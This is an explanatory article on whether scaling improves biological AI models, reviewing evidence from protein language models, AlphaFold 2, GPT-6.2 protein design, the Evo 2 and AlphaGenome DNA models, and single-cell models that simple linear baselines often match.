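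Imagine a database with 1,000 versions of a protein. Of these, 900 come from closely related bacteria and all have leucine at a certain position. The other 100 come from a wide range of species, and half have leucine and half isoleucine, which work equally well. A model that matches the frequencies exactly gives leucine 95% and isoleucine 5%, so the mutation scores:

ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ −2.9

The model would score a harmless change as damaging. If the 900 near-copies counted as a single sequence, the score would be close to zero. A larger model can match the biased frequencies more closely, which lowers its loss but makes this score worse. *Protein Language Models*, which introduced a family of small models called AMPLIFY, argues more generally that scaling up helps only if the databases represent fitness accurately.

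Protein databases therefore often group similar sequences and keep one from each group. UniRef100 merges only identical sequences, while UniRef50 keeps one representative of each group whose members are at least 50% identical. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) shows that UniRef100 has grown much faster than UniRef50 since 2011. New entries increasingly resemble old ones, so the number of sequences overstates how much new information arrives each year.

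The total amount of data is also modest. Cai and colleagues put the training data of ESM3, one of the largest protein models, at about 771 billion tokens, a twentieth of what Meta used for Llama 3. Some kinds of protein have much less data. *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models* finds that data rather than compute limits models of antibodies, whose two chains have to be sequenced as a pair. It estimates that an antibody model equivalent to the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 would need about 5.5 million paired sequences.

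### What 13 years of new sequences added

Spinner and colleagues tested the effect of data directly by training 14 AMPLIFY models with the same design, each on a different year's version of UniRef100, from 2011 to 2024. They scored the models on 213 ProteinGym experiments. The scores went up and down across the years, and fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained about a billion sequences in that time. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38.

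The trends behind the averages differed by protein and by type of experiment. Predictions generally improved over the years for proteins with many known relatives, but improved less or got worse for proteins with few. They improved most consistently for experiments that measured an organism's growth or survival. Language models also improve unevenly, and their scores on many tasks do not improve as loss falls.

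Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached saturation, the point at which more data stops helping, because the scores still change as data is added or removed each year. But they trained only once on each year's data, and the five copies of ESM-1v show how much results can depend on chance. Repeated runs with different random numbers would show how much of the variation came from the data.

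Laboratory measurements helped much more than extra sequences. The team fed the models' internal representations of each protein variant into a simple regression and trained it on some of the laboratory results. With 10% of the results for a protein, the average correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80% it reached about 0.68. These figures are somewhat inflated, because different mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and the test data. When the team kept each position in only one of the two sets, more measurements still helped, but the year of the sequence data made no consistent difference.

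Sequence data clearly helped with β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics and has many known relatives. The zero-shot correlation rose from about 0.25 with the 2011 data to over 0.6 with the most recent. A regression trained on one laboratory experiment from 2012 reached about 0.6 with any of the models, while sequences alone reached that level only around 2020. However, the later experiments used for testing covered almost the same mutations as the 2012 experiment, so the regression had already been trained on results for most of the mutations it had to rank. This gave it a big advantage over a model trained on no such results.

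### A small model with nearly the same perplexity

Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found that size made little difference even to how well models predicted amino acids. They trained models with 5 million to 650 million parameters for a single pass through the data, and all of them levelled off at a loss of about 2.4.

They then trained a model with 35 million parameters on 20 million sequences, stopping once it reached that plateau. This took an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip.

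| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Serrano and colleagues' model | 35 million | 11.43 |
| ESM-2 | 15 billion | 10.98 |
| xTrimoPGLM | 100 billion | 10.81 |

A model that guessed evenly among the 20 amino acids would score 20, so all three models do much better than guessing, and their scores are fairly close. If the small model saw all 20 million sequences, about 6.5 billion tokens, its training took about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The largest xTrimoPGLM took over 400,000 times as much.

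The comparison is only rough, because Serrano and colleagues took the two larger models' figures from the xTrimoPGLM paper, and perplexity depends heavily on the test proteins. Their own test used sequences at most 50% identical to the training data. They suspect that ESM-2's repeated passes over its data mainly help with proteins similar to those in its training data.

The study's attempt to find the best model size did not work well. One of its formulas recommends a model with 50 billion parameters for a compute budget of 10¹⁷ FLOP. By the rule of 6, that budget would cover only about 330,000 tokens, or roughly 1,000 proteins, which is too little data to train a useful model of that size. The study is therefore better as evidence that small models can reach the plateau with little compute than as a guide to choosing model size.

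### Where larger protein models did better

In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspected that protein models had stalled because developers kept adding parameters without adding new data. They trained over 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters on up to 200 billion unique tokens. When they repeated the usual UniRef sequences, models that predict the next amino acid showed diminishing returns, and models that fill in missing amino acids began to memorise the training data.

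The team then added metagenomic sequences, which come from all the DNA in a sample such as soil or seawater, including that of microbes nobody has grown in a laboratory. With 939 million sequences in total, the plateau disappeared and the loss followed scaling laws for both types of model. Cheng and colleagues used the laws to choose the settings for two large models, with 7.2 billion and 10.7 billion parameters. Both did better on practical tasks than earlier models trained with a similar amount of compute.

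As with Chinchilla, the improvement came from a better balance between parameters and data. This suggests that some of the disappointing results for large protein models reflect poor training choices rather than a limit on the benefits of size. The result does not refute Notin's argument about mutations, because a model can predict amino acids better and still rank mutations worse.

ESM3 is larger, at 98 billion parameters, and it was trained on protein structures and descriptions of function as well as sequences. Users can therefore specify part of a structure or a function and have the model complete the protein. Researchers used it to design a working fluorescent protein that is only distantly related to any known natural one. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much size contributed, because the kinds of training data changed too.

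ProGen3 provides better evidence because its developers tested proteins from models of different sizes in the laboratory. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (Bhatnagar et al., 2025) describes versions with up to 46 billion parameters, the largest trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The developers used the models to generate new proteins, then checked whether cells could produce them. Larger models generated viable proteins from a much wider range of families.

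A benchmark like ProteinGym measures how well a model ranks small changes to a known protein. That depends mostly on knowledge of the protein's family, so the benchmark can't detect this kind of improvement. Generating proteins from many families requires the model to store information about all of them, and a larger model can store more. Larger language models are better at recalling obscure facts for much the same reason.

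Bhatnagar and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from further training on laboratory measurements, both in predicting fitness and in generating sequences. That fits the explanation Hou and colleagues gave for the decline. A fine-tuned model no longer has to score a mutation by the probability it assigns to it, so overconfidence matters less, and the model can use what it learned in pretraining. Before this training, the 46-billion-parameter ProGen3 ranks mutations less accurately than the 3-billion version, so a zero-shot test can make the better model for fine-tuning look weaker.

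OpenAI reports a similar pattern for GPT-4b micro, a protein model it built for work with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. Perplexity and protein benchmark results improved predictably as the model and its training data grew. OpenAI had added information about each protein's evolution and function to the training data, which may help explain why scaling helped. It also warns that computer-only tests are often of limited value, because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

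### AlphaFold 2 and GPT-6.2

The best-known success in this field is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised model of modest size, with well under a billion parameters. It predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. In 2020 it reached close to experimental accuracy in CASP14, a contest in which the organisers hold back the true structures until everyone has submitted predictions.

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its strength from its inputs and design. It starts by collecting and aligning related sequences, which reveal the amino acids that mutate together. The main network then passes information back and forth between this alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. It also updates the table using the geometric rule that if one amino acid is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first and third can't be far apart. A final part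 of the network turns the table into positions for the atoms.

AlphaFold is also trained directly on its task of predicting protein structure. DeepMind trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that has grown from 7 structures in 1971 to over 250,000 today. ESM-2 learns to fill gaps in protein sequences, and researchers hope this will also teach it about structure and function. Epoch AI finds that the leading protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as leading specialised models such as AlphaFold.

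AlphaFold 2 shows that a small model can lead its field when it has the right information, but a larger version might have been better still. Its specialisation also limits it. It depends heavily on related sequences, and Cai and colleagues report that it largely fails to predict how a single destabilising mutation disrupts a structure.

OpenAI took almost the opposite approach with GPT-6.2, a general model. Its November 2026 paper, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. In one example, the task was to design a small protein that attaches to IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed ways the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support those arrangements.

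A company called Onava made and tested the designs. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) gives the results for each target:

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |
| Total | 35 of 322 (10.9%) |

GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, so the 10.9% is a result for the whole combination. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares it with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. That comparison is loose because more than half of GPT-6.2's successes came from one target, so the choice of targets can greatly change the rate. A fair test would use the same targets and give both models' shapes to the same specialised tools.

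A second experiment had higher success rates, but its task was easier because it started from proteins that already bound their targets. The models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. Of 272 redesigned sequences for fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 still bound.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones on a computer:

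| Task | OpenAI's result | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% (an unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

On the first task, GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI warns that its models may have memorized some benchmark answers from their training data, which would inflate these figures. The laboratory results are less likely to have this problem, especially for proteins that did not exist before the experiment.

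Progress in general-purpose models does seem to carry over to biology. GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on stability, compared with 0.41 for GPT-5.6. OpenAI has not said how much compute went into either model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from scale. Better data and reasoning training could also explain it, since GPT-6.2 can draw on the chemistry and biology in its training text and test its ideas with code, while a model like ESM-2 learns only from sequences.

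GPT-6.2 is still weak at predicting a complete structure from a sequence, the task on which AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy six years earlier. GPT-4 used about 30 times as much training compute as the largest xTrimoPGLM, and GPT-6.2 may well have used more than GPT-4. If so, a general model trained with far more compute than any of these protein models is still worse than a small specialised one at a central problem in the field, though it has outperformed specialised models on some design tests.

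## DNA and cell models

Models of DNA and of whole cells have also grown larger, with mixed results. The 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a DNA model, recognises some harmful mutations better than the smaller version does, but changing the training data made a bigger difference on the same tests. Models trained on tens of millions of cells have often failed to beat simple arithmetic at predicting the effects of changing a gene's activity.

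### How Evo 2 learns from DNA

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed Evo 2 with partners including Nvidia. The model treats each of the four DNA letters as a token and learns to predict the next one. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a version with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. By the rule of 6, training took 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about seven times as much as GPT-3 and 22 times the threshold for biological models in Biden's order.

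*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes Evo 2 as matching the scale of the most powerful text models. But Evo 2's developers estimate that Meta used 16 times as much compute for Llama 3.1-405B as they used for Evo 2.

Plant and animal genomes contain long repetitive stretches that are less useful to predict, so the Evo 2 team gave errors in repeats a tenth of the normal weight in the loss. Training began with passages of up to 8,192 letters, mostly in or near genes, then moved to passages of up to a million letters so that the model could learn how distant parts of a genome work together.

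Evo 2 scores a mutation by how much the mutation lowers the probability the model assigns to the surrounding DNA. Researchers can check these scores against ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants that experts have classified as harmful or harmless. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful variant as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

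### What the larger Evo 2 did better

Evo 2 also has a version with about 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion letters. The table compares the two versions' zero-shot scores on ClinVar. "Other changes" are mostly insertions and deletions.

| Type of variant | Evo 2, 7 billion | Evo 2, 40 billion | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single letters, protein-coding DNA | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.958 (AlphaMissense) |
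| Other changes, protein-coding DNA | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.809 (ESM-1b) |
| Single letters, noncoding DNA | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.991 (CADD) |
| Other changes, noncoding DNA | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.926 (PhyloP) |

The larger version improved most on insertions and deletions in noncoding DNA, where the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 6.6% to 2.9%. In protein-coding DNA, it was only slightly better on single-letter changes and no better on other changes. The larger version also used about 24 times the training compute, because it had more parameters and more training data, so the table doesn't show how much the parameters alone contributed.

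Smaller specialised methods still perform best on single-letter changes to DNA. AlphaMissense adapts AlphaFold to score changes to a single amino acid, and CADD combines many kinds of evidence. Even PhyloP, a statistic that measures how little each position has changed during evolution, scored 0.857 on single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA, slightly above the larger Evo 2 model. Evo 2's advantage is that it can also score insertions, deletions and changes in noncoding DNA, which AlphaMissense can't.

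As with language models, parameter count is a poor guide to performance across model families. Nucleotide Transformer, an earlier DNA model with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 0.505 on single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA, about the same as guessing. *Transformer models in genomics* reports that HyenaDNA, a much smaller model, is competitive with it on several benchmarks. On the same single-letter test, the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 did slightly worse than the 650-million-parameter version, and larger protein models often do worse than smaller ones on mutations.

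To test what the training data contributed, the Evo 2 team also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model on whole genomes instead of the regions around genes, and stopped when its loss levelled off. The table gives AUROC scores for this model and for the two Evo 2 models before their training on very long passages. Some mutations in the BRCA1 gene greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Splicing is the step in which a cell cuts and joins RNA before making a protein.

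| Test | 7 billion, whole genomes | 7 billion, regions around genes | 40 billion, regions around genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 variants | 0.793 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| ClinVar, single letters | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
| ClinVar, other changes | 0.897 | 0.939 | 0.961 |
| Variants that affect splicing | 0.791 | 0.826 | 0.817 |

On all four tests, better data helped more than increasing the model to 40 billion parameters. On BRCA1, the better data added 0.098 to the score, while the larger model added only 0.006. In a trial with two 550-million-parameter models, giving repeats a lower weight raised the ClinVar score from 0.63 to 0.73 at the same point in training.

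Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data to make the model harder to misuse. Without that data, even with 40 billion parameters, the model's scores showed no correlation with how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses, and when it generated such proteins, the results were close to random.

Later work got better results from smaller versions of the model. The project's code page, *Evo 2*, advertises a 20-billion-parameter model that performs like the 40-billion one at twice the speed. *Interpretable variant effect prediction* reports that a classifier trained on the 7-billion version's internal representations reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 ClinVar variants. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so its score is not directly comparable with the zero-shot results, but it shows that the 7-billion version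 contained much more useful information than its zero-shot scores revealed.

Evo 2 can also write DNA. Arc Institute's 2026 update, *Evo 2*, reports that 16 of 285 designs for a small virus that infects bacteria worked in the laboratory. Evo 2 did better at this than Evo 1, but Arc thinks this is probably because of its improved architecture rather than its size.

In another experiment, the team used Evo 2 to design DNA in which chosen stretches would be open to the cell's machinery. At each step, Evo 2 generated many short pieces, and two specialised models, Enformer and Borzoi, selected the best ones. Designs improved steadily as Evo 2 generated more candidates, which uses compute that the training total doesn't include. When researchers put the DNA into mouse cells, the measured patterns of open DNA closely matched the predictions, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95.

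### AlphaGenome and the use of measurements

Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome is trained on laboratory measurements as well as DNA. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model takes a million letters of DNA as input and predicts 5,930 sets of measurements for human cells. These include how much RNA the cells make from each gene and which parts of the DNA are open. To estimate a variant's effect, researchers run the model on the DNA with and without the change and compare the two predictions.

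AlphaGenome's predictions are more specific than Evo 2's score, which only indicates how unusual a change looks in light of evolution. AlphaGenome can predict that a variant will raise the activity of a particular gene in a particular tissue. However, it covers only humans and mice, while Evo 2 covers all kinds of organisms.

AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside model in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects, losing only to Pangolin, a specialised splicing model. In one test, the models predicted whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. With thresholds set so that 90% of the predictions were right, AlphaGenome made predictions for 41% of known variants and Borzoi for 19%.

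These results show how much a model can gain from training on the right measurements. They don't show whether AlphaGenome is better than Evo 2, because Avsec and colleagues mainly compared it with other task-specific models. In separate experiments, AlphaGenome improved when it trained on longer stretches of DNA, and combining several kinds of measurement generally helped. DeepMind then distilled up to 64 trained models into a single model that scores a variant in under a second on one Nvidia H100 chip.

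Outside tests have been less favourable. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* compared AlphaGenome's predictions with laboratory measurements of variants in lung cells. The predicted changes in RNA were almost unrelated to the measured effects (correlation −0.17). Across all its outputs, AlphaGenome predicted a strong effect for 62% of the variants that changed activity in the laboratory, but also for 47% of those that did not. This evidence is limited, because only 29 variants changed activity and the laboratory test measured DNA outside its natural place in the genome. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint in which AlphaGenome did poorly at explaining why the same gene is more active in some people than in others.

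### How cell models read gene activity

Nearly all the cells in a body have the same DNA but use different genes. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA copies of each of roughly 20,000 genes. Cell models treat each gene as a token and each cell as a sentence.

Genes have no natural order and their activity is a quantity, so developers have to choose how to present them to a model. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* describes two approaches. Geneformer ranks the genes in each cell by activity, after adjusting for how active each gene usually is, and learns to fill in hidden genes. scGPT keeps the identity of each gene, assigns its activity to one of several levels, and learns to predict hidden levels.

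Ranking genes by activity loses information about how active each one is. Suppose three genes have adjusted activities of 100, 10 and 1 in one cell and 12, 11 and 10 in another. Geneformer receives the same order for both, although the first gene is about eight times as active in the first cell.

Developers hope that a model trained this way will learn how genes work together and be useful for many tasks. One of the most valuable would be predicting how a cell responds when a drug or a genetic change switches a gene on or off. Good predictions would save laboratories many experiments.

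### The benchmark that simple formulas won

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested whether deep-learning models could predict the effects of gene perturbations. They compared five models pretrained on large collections of cells (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE) and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA. Geneformer, scBERT and UCE were not designed for the task, so the team added a simple formula to convert their outputs into predictions of gene activity.

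The first test used data from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line. The team trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other 62 pairs. The team repeated this with five random splits and measured the error on the 1,000 most active genes.

They also tried two simple baselines. One always predicted no change from untreated cells. The other added the effects of the two single changes:

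predicted activity for A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity in untreated cells

Suppose a gene's activity, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 2.0 in untreated cells, 3.0 when scientists activate A and 1.5 when they activate B. The formula predicts 3.0 + 1.5 − 2.0 = 2.5 when they activate both. It needs no data on pairs, but all seven deep-learning models made larger errors than the formula did.

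Adding the separate effects of two genes is hard to beat as a prediction because most effects add up. Across all the pairs, only about 4% of the measurements differed clearly from the sum. A more complex model should be able to find these exceptions, called genetic interactions, but none of the models found them better than the baseline that predicts no change. The models seldom predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effect, and were usually wrong when they did. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave nearly the same prediction whichever genes the scientists had changed.

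The second test asked for the effects of changing single genes that the models had not seen changed in training. It used three datasets in which scientists had reduced gene activity. One baseline simply predicted the average result over all the genetic changes in the training data. The other was a linear model:

predicted activity = average activity + G × W × P

G holds ten numbers that describe the gene whose activity is being predicted, and P holds ten that describe the gene the scientists changed. W is a ten-by-ten table that links the two. None of the deep-learning models that could be tested this way consistently beat either baseline.

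Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then put gene descriptions from scGPT and scFoundation into the linear model. This beat the simple average, but did not consistently beat the linear model that used only the training data. Taking P from experiments that had changed genes in a different cell line consistently beat everything else. Data from experiments that change cells therefore helped much more than data from millions of undisturbed cells.

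The benchmark also includes a small test of model size, in which the team found no difference in performance between the 4-layer and 33-layer versions of UCE.

The study is limited to four datasets, all from cell lines that laboratories have grown for years, and to at most three days of fine-tuning. The team did ask the models' developers to review its code. CPA's developers suggested a correction, but the team kept the original code because the correction made CPA's results worse.

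### Disputes over metrics

*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reports that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models at predicting genetic changes. *Systema* tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets and found that simple averages did about as well.

But *Systema* also points to a weakness in such tests. Many genetic changes put a cell under similar stress and so produce similar responses. If 90% of the measured change is common to all of them, a method that always predicts the average scores very well even though it can't distinguish the effects of different genes. A model that captures some of the remaining 10% may score little better, or worse if it gets the common part slightly wrong.

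Cai and colleagues cite a study that calibrated its metrics to avoid this problem. It compared each model with both an uninformative average and a result known to be good. On the calibrated metrics, several deep-learning models beat the simple baselines. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, describes the question as still open and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use.

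The objection is weaker for the test of genetic interactions, because that test measures only departures from the sum of two effects, and the deep-learning models did no better there. Simple methods also remain competitive on a related task, predicting how an untested group of cells will respond to a known stimulus. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports this on four datasets.

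Pretrained cell models have a clearer advantage when labelled examples are very scarce. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* found that many of them beat raw gene activity at recognising cell types from a single labelled cell of each type. Without any labelled examples, the models rarely did better than strong older methods. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* also found that, on most datasets, scGPT and Geneformer were worse at separating cell types than methods as simple as selecting the genes whose activity varies most.

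Newer models rely more on experiments that change cells. Arc trained a model called State on large collections of such experiments, and in 2025 Arc launched the Virtual Cell Challenge, a yearly contest for models that predict how cells respond. A shared contest prevents developers from choosing their own tests, but the organisers still have to choose a metric on which a model can't score well by predicting a simple average.

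### More cells and larger models

Cell datasets have grown quickly. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* describes expanding Geneformer's training data from about 30 million cells to 104 million. It reports that performance followed a power law as parameters increased, much as the loss of language models does.

Lower loss may not lead to better results on biological tasks. DenAdel and colleagues (2024) tested whether more cells help by training several hundred models on different portions of a collection of 22.2 million cells. Performance on tasks such as recognising cell types tended to level off after a small fraction of the data. Making the collection more diverse did not reliably help either. The study mostly used fairly small models, and larger ones might make better use of more cells. But it suggests that going from 30 million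 cells to 100 million will bring little improvement on such tasks with current methods.

Among DNA and cell models, C2S-Scale, from Yale University and Google, provides the strongest evidence that size helps. It represents each cell as a list of gene names, ordered from most to least active, and trains ordinary language models on these lists together with biological text. Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) tested versions with 410 million to 27 billion parameters and found that the larger ones did better on several tasks, including identifying cell types and generating realistic cells.

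The 27-billion-parameter model also made a prediction that laboratory tests supported. The team used it to search over 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only when a weak immune signal was already present. The model identified silmitasertib, which researchers had not previously linked to this effect. In human cells of a type absent from the training data, the drug and a low dose of the signal together raised the relevant marker by about 50%, while the drug alone had no effect. Google said its smaller models could not identify this dependence on the immune signal.

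This is more impressive than a benchmark score, but one confirmed drug doesn't show how often such predictions are right. The size comparison is also imperfect because the smallest models were built on Pythia, an older family of language models, and the largest on Google's Gemma 2. The larger models may have gained from better knowledge of the scientific literature as well as from learning more about cells. Cai and colleagues mention separate evidence that text already contains some of what cell models learn. If that explains the gains, C2S-Scale benefits from size partly because it is a language model.

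### Why cells and genomes differ from text

A page of text contains exactly the words its author wrote, but a measurement of a cell misses much of what is there. Suppose a machine detects each RNA copy with a probability of 10%. If a gene has five copies in a cell, the chance of detecting none is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The gene would look inactive more than half the time. Laboratories also use different equipment and methods, which leave their own patterns in the data. Learning these patterns, like learning the uneven sampling in protein databases, lowers a model's loss without teaching it more biology.

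Most cell data also come from unaltered cells. The activity of two genes may rise and fall together because one controls the other or because a third gene controls both. The counts can look the same in both cases, but switching off one gene would affect the other only if it controls the other. Filling in hidden genes teaches a model which genes are active together, but a biologist planning an experiment needs to know what causes what.

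Experiments that change cells can show how they respond, but such experiments are scarce. Sequencing also destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same one before and after a change. Researchers have to compare separate groups of treated and untreated cells, which adds noise. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* lists the shortage of such experiments among the main limits on cell models, along with a bias towards well-studied tissues.

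Biology also has no agreed test of general ability comparable to the Epoch Capabilities Index. DNA models have several competing benchmarks, and some kinds of cell data have hardly any. Even a good score can be poor evidence that a model uses the biological data. Cai and colleagues describe a check in which BioReason, a system that feeds Evo 2's representation of DNA into a language model, was just as accurate when researchers shuffled the biological input.

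For these reasons, Cai and colleagues think biological models may improve more through new kinds of data, and designs suited to that data, than through scale alone. Evidence from Evo 2's training data and Ahlmann-Eltze's linear model supports this view. Size may still become important, because a larger model may be needed to use richer data once it exists.

Collecting those data will take careful planning, because changing every pair of the roughly 20,000 human genes would require about 200 million experiments for a single type of cell. Cai and colleagues suggest that models could help choose the most informative experiments, and that robotic laboratories could run them and return the results for further training.
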